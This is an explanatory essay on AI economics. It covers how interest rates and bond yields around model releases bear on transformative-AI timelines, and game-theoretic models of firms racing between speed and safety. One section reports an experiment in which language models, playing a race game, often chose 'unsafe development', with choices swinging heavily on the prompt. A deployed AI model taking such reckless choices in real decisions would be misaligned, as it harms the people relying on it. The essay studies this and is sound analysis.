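The relevant rate is the real interest rate, *r*, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Savers who lend money for a year value each dollar repaid less than a dollar today, for up to three reasons. They are impatient, at a rate *ρ* a year. They may not live to spend the money, and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. And if their consumption grows by *g*, an extra dollar will matter less to them, by an amount that depends on *γ*, their aversion to uneven consumption. With *γ* = 1, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar half as much, and with *γ* = 2, a quarter as much.

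The saver is indifferent between spending and lending when

(1 + *r*)(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *δ*)(1 + *g*)^(−*γ*) = 1

which for small numbers is approximately

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*.

With 1% impatience, no extinction risk, *γ* = 1 and 2% growth, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 20%, the rate rises to 21%. But 2% growth with an 18% yearly risk of extinction also gives 21%, so a safety team couldn't tell from a high rate alone whether investors expected faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

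Uncertainty, by contrast, lowers interest rates, because people save more when they can't predict their income. A fuller version of the formula subtracts ½*γ*²*σ*², where *σ* is the typical size of surprises in yearly consumption growth. For a whole economy, *σ* might be 2%, which makes the term negligible. For a worker who might lose a job to AI, *σ* might be closer to 20%, which lowers the rate by two percentage points when *γ* = 1.

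Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this logic to forecast AI. They argued that long-term real rates should rise sharply at the prospect of AI that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. In their original post, from January 2023, they noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

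The argument depends on growth expectations moving real rates in practice, which earlier studies had often failed to find. In a paper last updated in June 2026, Chow and colleagues used yields on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and professional inflation forecasts for 89. According to the summary in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), they found that medium-term real rates are higher in countries where people expect faster growth, and where growth turns out faster. That is decent support for the formula at ordinary growth rates, but the data include no country where people expected 30% growth.

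The new version also lists exceptions in an appendix, including one about new goods. If growth mostly brings things that money can't buy today, such as a cure for dementia, a dollar may be worth more later, which would give people a reason to keep saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

### A bond that matures in thirty years

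Suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years and then jumps to 20%. With the same 1% impatience and *γ* = 1, the yearly interest rate is 3% for ten years and 21% for the next twenty. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end should yield the average, (10 × 3% + 20 × 21%)/30 = 15%. With continuous compounding, if that payment is $100, the bond would sell today for $40.66 if growth were sure to stay at 2%, and for $1.11 if the jump were certain.

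Investors who are unsure which path they are on should pay the average of the two prices, weighted by probability. That price determines the yield.

| Chance of the growth jump | Price of $100 in 30 years | Yield | Average of the two yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | $36.70 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 50% | $20.88 | 5.2% | 9.0% |
| 90% | $5.07 | 9.9% | 13.8% |
| 100% | $1.11 | 15.0% | 15.0% |

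The yield moves so little at first because a bond can't be worth less than zero. A 10% chance that the bond becomes worthless takes 10% off its price, which adds about a third of a percentage point to the annual yield over 30 years. A 10% chance of extinction during those years would have almost the same effect.

This weakens the claim that low rates refute short timelines. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) called a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI being developed in the next 20 years. But in the example above, the one-year rate stays at 3% even if the jump is certain, because growth over the coming year is still 2%. The paper also cited a 30-year real rate of 1.6%, which is better evidence and suggests that investors as a group weren't confident of explosive growth or doom. It can't exclude a 10% chance, because nobody knows to within a third of a percentage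 point what the yield would have been without AI.

Estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances fade, show how large that uncertainty is. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) compares four models based on bond prices, whose estimates differ by about a percentage point. Most estimates have risen by about a point since 2020. Much of that rise came before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so it would be a mistake to read it as a 27% chance of the growth jump, which is what a one-point rise in the 30-year yield would correspond to in the worked example.

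Professional forecasters expect something much more ordinary. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that their median forecast of productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, while the real interest rate implied by their answers rose from about 1.0% to 1.7%. Both moved in the direction the formula predicts but remain far below 20%. Forecasters can also be collectively wrong, as Todd's scorecard of AI predictions showed. A company that relied on the bond market for warning of transformative AI could easily get none until most investors were already convinced.

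### What yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi look at changes in bond prices, so they don't need to choose the right baseline. If investors learn something about the future of AI from a model release, bond prices should move around that date. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They track ordinary US Treasuries with maturities of one to 30 years and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) with maturities of two to 20 years.

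The main window runs from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 after. On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because of leaks, since some outside experts had early access to the models.

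To check whether chance could produce such a pattern, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. The pooled result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in the shorter window of 15 days either side, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once (*p* = 0.039), but not in the 30-day window (*p* = 0.132).

They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that looked like good news for AI progress, and they did so in both windows (*p* = 0.007 and 0.040). If good news lowers yields, disappointing releases should raise them, but the 13 had no clear effect. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these were mildly good news by a different measure, since forecasters' odds of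 human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly around them on average.

The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered only releases in 2023–4 and also found falling yields. The pattern has therefore held through more than a year of new data, which counts in its favour.

Thirty releases are still very few. The 61-day windows around them add up to 1,830 days in a period with roughly 800 trading days, so the average trading day falls in more than two windows. In 2025, with 16 releases, it fell in nearly four. The regression separates the effects of overlapping releases by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. The result changes little when any one release is left out, but it loses statistical significance when certain pairs or trios of releases are left out. Christensen and Rudebusch also found an error in Andrews and Farboodi's list, which dated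 Google's release of Gemini 2.0 Flash seven weeks after the actual date of 11 December 2024.

The choice of models matters even more. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, bringing the sample to 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the median closed release and rose by about ten around the median open one, so the combined effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back, which fits poorly with Andrews and Farboodi's main result.

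Christensen and Rudebusch object that long windows pick up unrelated news. They used three-day windows around 26 releases and still found that their estimates of the natural rate fell, by 23 to 35 basis points in total. But those estimates also fell by an average of 23 basis points around Federal Reserve meetings, while the natural rate was rising overall. It seems fairly likely that yields fell around releases of leading closed models, but much less certain that the models caused the fall.

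### Two ways to read the fall

Andrews and Farboodi allow two broad readings. One treats the whole economy as a single saver, as the formula above does. With *γ* = 2, the average release would have lowered either investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points or their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either a disaster that ends humanity or such abundance that money stops mattering. The two figures are equivalent because 2 × 0.049 = 0.098.

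The probability falls by a total of 2.93 percentage points over 30 releases. For that to be right, investors would have had to put the yearly chance at nearly 3% or more in November 2022 and then become calmer as forecasts of AGI moved closer, which is hard to believe. A change in this probability also can't be the whole explanation, because it should not affect the price of an ordinary Treasury relative to a TIPS of the same maturity. That ratio rose at long maturities, though only by slightly more than chance would explain.

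The other reading is that investors expect faster growth, but expect the gains to go to people who don't set the price of safe bonds. Strictly, *g* in the formula is the consumption growth of whoever is deciding whether to buy the bond. If AI makes shareholders rich while workers expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, workers with *γ* = 1 and 1% impatience would accept a real rate of zero. Rich households may also save most of their AI gains and put some of that money into bonds. Andrews and Farboodi also consider whether AI growth makes US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around releases.

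*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how households compete for capital before transformative AI arrives. In the model, AI takes over all human work, and each household receives a share of the AI labour that depends on its capital. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more AI labour, so households try to accumulate capital beforehand. Bonds bring no such share, so borrowers must offer much higher interest rates to attract lenders. One-year real rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The households' efforts cancel out, as they do when companies race to build AI, and all the households end up consuming less.

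Actual rates are far below 10%, but the mechanism could still be right. The model assumes that all households share the timelines of people who follow AI closely, and Maresca thinks the average household probably doesn't.

In 2026 Maresca reached the opposite result with a model in which households differ. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that wealth moves towards people who own risky assets, while the people who price safe bonds may lose labour income and miss the gains. The same belief about AI can therefore produce a rate above 10% or close to zero, so the bond market is a poor gauge of timelines until economists know which mechanism is stronger.

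### Borrowing for data centres

AI can also affect interest rates directly, whatever people believe about the distant future, because companies that build data centres compete with other borrowers for funds. All else equal, this competition should push real rates up. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an August article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reports that five companies' spending is heading for nearly $1 trillion a year by 2027, compared with about $5.5 trillion of private investment in the whole US economy.

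So far, weaker home building has largely offset the growth in AI spending, and private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of US output since 2018. High interest rates have held back construction, and data centres may also be drawing money and materials away from housing. If housing recovered while AI spending kept growing, the upward pressure on rates would be much stronger. A Reuters columnist argues that long-term bond markets may already be starting to adjust to the latest spending plans.

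Horwich found no sign that frightened workers are saving more. The US saving rate has mostly fallen since generative AI became widely known and is close to historic lows. That counts against precautionary saving as an explanation for falling yields, at least for households as a whole. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, also doubts that many people expect a richer economy to make them richer, which weakens the idea that hopeful households will save less.

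Households that own shares are spending more, however. The S&P 500 share index rose 80% between ChatGPT's launch and late July 2026. McKay estimates that people spend about three cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth, which raises consumption by between 0.5% and 1% of US output. This extra spending pushes interest rates up even if shareholders have never thought about explosive growth.

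Companies' spending is a clue to what they expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the capital spending of five firms to estimate the productivity boom that would justify it, and finds that one boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. But companies also spend to avoid losing customers to rivals, so a model that ignores competition will overstate how much growth they expect.

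### What share prices add

Unlike government bonds, share prices show which businesses investors expect to gain from AI. But share prices are much worse at showing when transformative AI will arrive or how much it will change.

The price of the stock market is roughly its yearly dividend divided by (*r* − *g*), the interest rate minus the growth rate of dividends. If dividends grow as fast as consumption and impatience is 1%, then with *γ* = 1, *r* − *g* is always 1%, so the market sells for 100 times its dividend whether growth is 2% or 20%. With *γ* = 2, raising growth from 2% to 20% cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to about five, because the higher interest rate outweighs the larger future dividends. With *γ* below 1, faster growth raises the price. Chow and colleagues reject share prices as a gauge of timelines in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, and their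 2023 paper explains that even the direction of the effect is ambiguous.

A single company's shares can still rise sharply if it takes business from others, but you can't tell from the price whether buyers expect a likely modest success or an unlikely enormous one, as with Anthropic's valuation. Some buyers may also pay more for AI shares than the expected profits justify because they want insurance against losing their jobs to AI. Andrews and Farboodi cite Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) for the idea that such hedging is one reason AI progress could raise share prices. In their own data, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved much around model releases.

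A rising share price is weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI, and would be even if markets were perfectly efficient. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out, citing the economist Eugene Fama, that any test of whether prices are right also tests the model used to estimate what they should be.

Share prices are least informative about catastrophe. A 10% chance of extinction in the near future would reduce Anthropic's value by only about 10%, or $150 billion, and its shares rose by more than that on their first day of trading.

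## Choosing between speed and safety when rivals are racing

Market prices don't help a company much in deciding how careful to be, partly because the best choice depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two companies are racing to build superhuman AI. The prize is worth 100, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and each has a 50% chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided, so each can expect 95% of 50, or 47.5. If only one rushes, the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%, but the rushing company's chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided rises to 70%. The rushing company can then expect 59.5 and the careful one 25.5. If both rush, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, their odds of winning are even again, and each can expect 37.5.

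Speed is each company's best choice whatever the other does. A company that rushes gets 59.5 instead of 47.5 if its rival is careful, and 37.5 instead of 25.5 if its rival also rushes. So both rush, and each ends up with 10 less than if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by confessing but would both do better if both stayed silent.

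Now suppose that rushing is much more dangerous, with a 40% chance of catastrophe if one company rushes and 60% if both do.

| Company's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff with lower danger | Payoff with higher danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | Careful | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 59.5 | 42 |
| Careful | Fast | 25.5 | 18 |
| Fast | Fast | 37.5 | 20 |

If both companies are careful, neither now gains by rushing. Rushing still raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, but it cuts the chance that there will be a prize to win from 95% to 60%. Together, these changes multiply its expected payoff by about 0.88 (1.4 × 0.63). With the lower danger, the same calculation gives 1.25, so rushing raises the expected payoff. Rushing starts to lower it when one company's rush pushes the chance of catastrophe above about 32%.

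If the rival rushes, however, rushing is slightly better than being careful (20 against 18). The situation is therefore stable when both companies are careful or when both rush, and a company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, it should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 27% chance that its rival will be careful too.

A model from the research organisation RAND has the same turning point. As the economist Tan describes it, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. RAND still expects incentives to favour acceleration until rivals can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post, includes the chance of losing control of AI in the payoffs and also rejects the prisoner's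 dilemma label. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes rivals more likely to race, an effect that a model with a single round of simultaneous choices leaves out.

In this example, a company's choice depends on how much danger its own speed adds, not on the total danger. If the chance of catastrophe were 40% whatever the companies did, the payoffs would be 30 each if both were careful, 42 for a company that rushed alone and 18 for its careful rival, and 30 each if both rushed. Rushing would again be the best choice. An executive who puts the chance of disaster at 25%, the top of Amodei's range, may still rush if one company's pace seems to make little difference to that chance.

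The best choice also depends on how much each company loses in a catastrophe beyond the prize. In the lower-danger version, rushing adds 10 percentage points to the risk and 12 to the expected payoff, whatever the rival does. If a catastrophe also lowered each company's payoff by more than 120, care would be the best choice for both. The people running a company may well value their own lives at more than 1.2 times the prize, but the company's accounts wouldn't show that loss.

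This literature began with the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team has some level of capability and can gain speed by giving up safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. The model also includes "enmity", or how strongly a team would dislike seeing a rival win. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams, more enmity and better information about rivals' capabilities can all increase the danger. Teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to drop any precaution that might lose them the race. This is a problem for proposals to make AI development more transparent, but the result doesn't hold in every model. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg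 and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can change their speed over time and finds that hidden capabilities make slowing down harder to sustain.

### How the number of companies changes the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI and makes a company less likely to reach it first. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

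A simple model shows why having more rivals can strengthen a company's incentive to trade safety for speed. Suppose a company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. Against one equally fast rival, speeding up by 10% raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%, a proportional gain of about 5%. Against nine such rivals, the same increase in speed raises its chance from 10% to 10.9%, a proportional gain of about 9%. The gain is nearly twice as large with nine rivals, while the loss of safety is the same.

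Suppose also that the winner's chance of causing a catastrophe equals the fraction of its resources that it spent on speed, and that a catastrophe destroys the prize. Each company will then move resources into speed until the benefit of a slightly higher chance of winning is cancelled by the lower chance of a safe outcome. With *n* equal companies, this happens when each spends (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) of its resources on speed, which is 33% for two companies, 40% for three, 44% for five and 47% for ten. A single company would spend almost nothing on speed, since this version gives it no reason to hurry. The first rival therefore adds most of the risk, and cutting the field from ten companies to five would reduce it only a little.

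Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A simple example shows why a company might race even when it expects winning to leave it worse off. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −150 to every company, and competition has pushed the chance of catastrophe to 50%. Reaching AGI first is then worth −25 on average (half of 100, minus half of 150). The company would prefer that nobody built AGI, since that outcome is worth zero. But if a rival will build it anyway at the same risk, coming second is worth −75, so the company does better by trying to win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work,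 that companies in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the market is below the critical size, it also lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe, because companies can do more safety work alongside their capability work, but in a larger market it raises that risk. A limit on compute could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two or three companies more dangerous. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In the model, a cautious public project also helps in some circumstances, partly because it may encourage private companies to be more careful.

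If the model is right, it also explains why the same executives warn about AI, invest billions in it and ask for regulation. A rule that binds every company removes the pressure to keep up, so a company may gain from supporting it even if it cares only about its own interests. Asking for regulation is therefore weak evidence about whether an executive is sincere.

The finding that more companies make the race riskier isn't settled. One of the three economists had reached nearly the opposite result a year earlier (Polborn 2025). In that model, all players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the most reckless of them, and adding players beyond the second reduces recklessness. Going from one developer to two is dangerous in both models, but they differ on the effect of adding more, so a regulator deciding whether to let two frontier companies merge can't rely on either model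 alone.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the risk of a huge disaster may not frighten rivals into waiting, because the loser of the race suffers the disaster too. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the calculation is the same for two companies.

Let *V* be the value of a working AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each side and *I* the cost of deploying first. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

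- deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a company subtracts one from the other to find what it gains by going first. The gain is *πV* − *I*. With *V* = 100, *π* = 80% and *I* = 20, that is 60, whatever the catastrophe term is.

| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Gain from going first |
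| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 1,000 | −140 | −200 | 60 |
| 2,000 | −340 | −400 | 60 |

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of AGI values at which companies deploy despite an expected loss. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for each side, a company deploys when AGI is worth more than 25 to it, but can expect a profit only above 275. The two sides together can expect a profit only above 525, because both would suffer the catastrophe. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe widens the suicide region, because it raises the 275 threshold to 525 but leaves the 25 threshold unchanged.

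The result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger is the same whoever goes first. If a company holds back and its rival launches a year later, the rival may have learned how to make its system safer in the meantime. In the example with *D* = 1,000, waiting is the better choice if it raises the chance of a safe outcome from 80% to more than 86%. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad (*D* = 10,000), just over 80.6% is enough. A worse disaster then gives companies more reason to wait, as it does in RAND's model. Tan replies that RAND's model describes companies deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes its rival will accelerate. That distinction is fair for the last few weeks of a race but less convincing for the years before, when there is still time for safety research to make a difference.

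A company may rush more if it believes its rival's system is less safe than its own. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 75%. It would then launch even a system with no commercial value, because its expected loss is 220 if it launches and 250 if it lets the rival launch. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the potential disaster. If both companies believe they are the safer one, both will hurry, even though at least one must be wrong. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman.

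Tan also predicts that a limited accident would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That seems too strong even within his model. If an accident cut people's estimate of the chance of success from 80% to 40%, the gain from going first would fall from 60 to 20. The gain would stay at 60 if the accident only made people think a catastrophe would be worse.

Companies become cautious again if the one that deploys first stands to lose something that its rival doesn't. Tan proposes that a company deposit money with an independent custodian before launch and lose the deposit if it deploys without a safety certificate. He calculates that the deposit must be twice the cost of catastrophe to align a company's decision with the interests of both sides. That is 2,000 in the example, but for a global disaster it is more than anyone could pay.

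Tan's own design needs a much smaller deposit, however. The calculation assumes that the company loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be misaligned, which has a 20% chance. Elsewhere Tan says the company would lose it for any uncertified launch. A deposit of 400 would then deter the company as much as one of 2,000 does in the calculation. If the machine is worth 100, the deposit only needs to exceed 60, because the company gains 60 by going first. That is a large deposit, but a company could pay it. The scheme would still depend on an inspector being able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

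The other remedy is to share AGI's value between the companies. If the second company receives half, neither gains by going first. In the example, a share of about 48% would delay deployment until it benefited the two companies combined, and a share above 37.5% would stop the launch of a machine worth 100. A windfall clause, which commits a company to giving away part of very large profits, could share the value this way if rivals were among the recipients.

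### What happened when people played the race

Most of this literature is theory, but for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

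Each unsafe choice raised the risk that a winner would lose everything earned in the game. For a winner who had always chosen unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always chose unsafe could each expect about 7 units, while two who always chose safe could each expect about 59. Players were still strongly tempted to choose unsafe, because a single unsafe move against someone who otherwise matched them was enough to win the whole prize.

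Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the share of unsafe choices after the first round was 56% in both groups. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played, and it didn't. In the group with a 10% maximum risk, which they added later, the unsafe share was 64%, but neither higher-risk group differed significantly from it in the main regression. That regression covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions and controlled for age, sex and nationality.

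They then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing an unsafe move roughly doubled after a rival made one. Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one further behind was more likely to choose unsafe next. This effect is barely significant in one version of the regression (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in a version that leaves out first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is the opposite, with players less likely to choose unsafe the further behind they were. These results are exploratory, and a new experiment should test them before anyone bases policy on them.

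Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much competition increased risk-taking. The setback also hit only the winner, so they were more like a company facing ruinous lawsuits than one that might destroy its rivals too. People still played unsafe more than half the time, despite a large risk to themselves. But the stakes were only a few pounds, and an executive with years to think and a board to answer to may act differently.

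In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. People chose the unsafe option 56% of the time over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

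Most of the models used a much narrower range of strategies than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option on nearly every move when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns. People's games covered all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns.

The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore make plausible-looking moves without tracking how they change the race.

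In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 84% to 87% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of rivals, but this is little help in settling the economists' disagreement because the payoffs and prompt length also changed. The follow-up is poor evidence about how executives behave, but it does give companies good reason to be wary of asking a language model how fast to go, since a company's description of itself in the prompt could largely determine the answer.

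### When safety helps a company win

Most of these results depend on three assumptions: that one company takes nearly all of the prize, that safety work slows progress, and that a catastrophe ruins everyone. Changing any of them can change what a company should do.

In the original two-company example, the winner takes 100 and the loser nothing. If the winner took 60 and the loser 40, a company with a careful rival would expect 47.5 from being careful and 45.9 from rushing. With a fast rival, it would expect 39.1 from being careful and 37.5 from rushing. Rushing becomes the better choice only when the winner's share exceeds about 65. So if AI is becoming a commodity, as some investors believe, the pressure to cut safety may be weaker than winner-take-all models imply.

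Competition can make companies deploy AI too early or too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can cause premature deployment, especially when companies use similar technology. But companies may also hold back so that rivals take the risk of testing the market and revealing the dangers. Waiting for this reason makes sense only if the first mover's accident would be survivable, and an accident with superhuman AI might not be.

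A company can do more about the assumption that safety slows progress than about the others. Suppose customers prefer the careful company's models because they make fewer mistakes and stay within their instructions. If this cuts the fast company's chance of winning from 70% to 55%, being careful becomes each company's best choice, whatever the other does. This is true whenever that chance is below about 56%, so safety has to remove most of the advantage of speed, but not all of it.

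Some safety work plausibly makes a company's products more attractive to customers. A business is more likely to give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent doesn't exceed its instructions, and methods that make models follow instructions also make them more useful. Competition then pushes companies to do more of this work. But customers pay for the safety they can observe and benefit from. They have less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people, and they can't easily judge the safety of a model that a company uses only for its own research. Some customers also want fewer restrictions, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the US government.

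A company that competes on safety may become very good at preventing embarrassing mistakes while still spending too little on preventing catastrophes. When planning, it could list the safety work that wins customers separately from the safety work that only slows it down. Competition will probably keep the first kind funded. Racing threatens the second kind, which needs a budget that the people responsible for beating rivals can't cut.

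## Deciding whether to slow down alone

A company decides every month how fast to develop AI, and its rivals can respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). In September, Amodei called for pacing, which means developing capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic would wait to pace development until it could coordinate with other companies and governments. It explained that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", according to Lawfare.

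Economists have built one model in which companies can hold each other back without any outside rule, and another in which a company that slows down alone achieves fairly little.

### When two companies can hold each other back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that can each change how fast they advance at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that people know how to control, rises at a fixed speed. Both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more capable one is above the threshold. Each company earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does, but both gain if they advance together.

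Suppose that the threshold rises at 0.6 of full speed, and that profits grow by 10% a year when both companies race. If both keep pace with the threshold instead, profits grow by 6% a year and there is no danger. Racing therefore adds four percentage points of growth, which is worth having only if the hazard is below 4% a year. In general, with a constant hazard *λ*, both companies do better by pacing when

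*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Here *g* is how fast the threshold moves, *α* is how fast a company's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is how fast its rival's progress lowers that profit. When both companies advance together, profit grows at *α* − *β*, which is 10%.

This condition describes what the companies would prefer. For pacing to last, it must also be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing course alone. If the companies see each other's progress immediately, the two conditions happen to have the same cutoff, 4%. Below it, either company can do better by racing forever, whatever the other does. Above it, each company can deter the other from racing by threatening to race in response.

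Racing can also remain an equilibrium when the hazard is above 4% a year. It stops being one only when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 10% a year if *α* is 25% and *β* is 15%.

| Hazard above the threshold | What can last |
| --- | --- |
| Below 4% a year | Racing only |
| 4% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing, depending on what each company expects of the other |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

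In the middle range, both companies would be better off if they both paced, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader slows until its rival catches up, finds it still racing, and starts racing again. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed.

Above 10%, the leading company gains from slowing down even if its rival never does. It benefits from spending some time at the threshold, where there is no hazard, before it resumes racing. A follower that slows down gives up profit without making anyone safer, because the hazard depends on the more capable company.

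Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. If the threshold rises at 0.8 times full speed instead of 0.6, both cutoffs halve, to 2% and 5%.

Companies can also slow down too late. If they are already above the threshold, they have to wait for safety to catch up, and they face the hazard while they wait. With a 6% hazard and a 15% discount rate, two equally advanced companies will wait up to about 22 months. If safety would take longer to catch up, both prefer to race, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold. Postponing restraint until the danger is obvious could therefore be a serious mistake.

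### How secrecy weakens restraint

AI companies use new AI systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed lag before a company's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger. A company that secretly races for a year while its rival stays at 60% of full speed gains a lead of about five months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead.

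Pacing now lasts only if the lag is short enough. These are the limits for the example above, again with a 15% discount rate:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
| --- | --- |
| 4% a year | None |
| 4.5% a year | 11 months |
| 5% a year | 23 months |
| 6% a year | About 4 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

With a 4.5% hazard and an 18-month lag, both companies would prefer pacing to racing, but they could not sustain that restraint because each would cheat.

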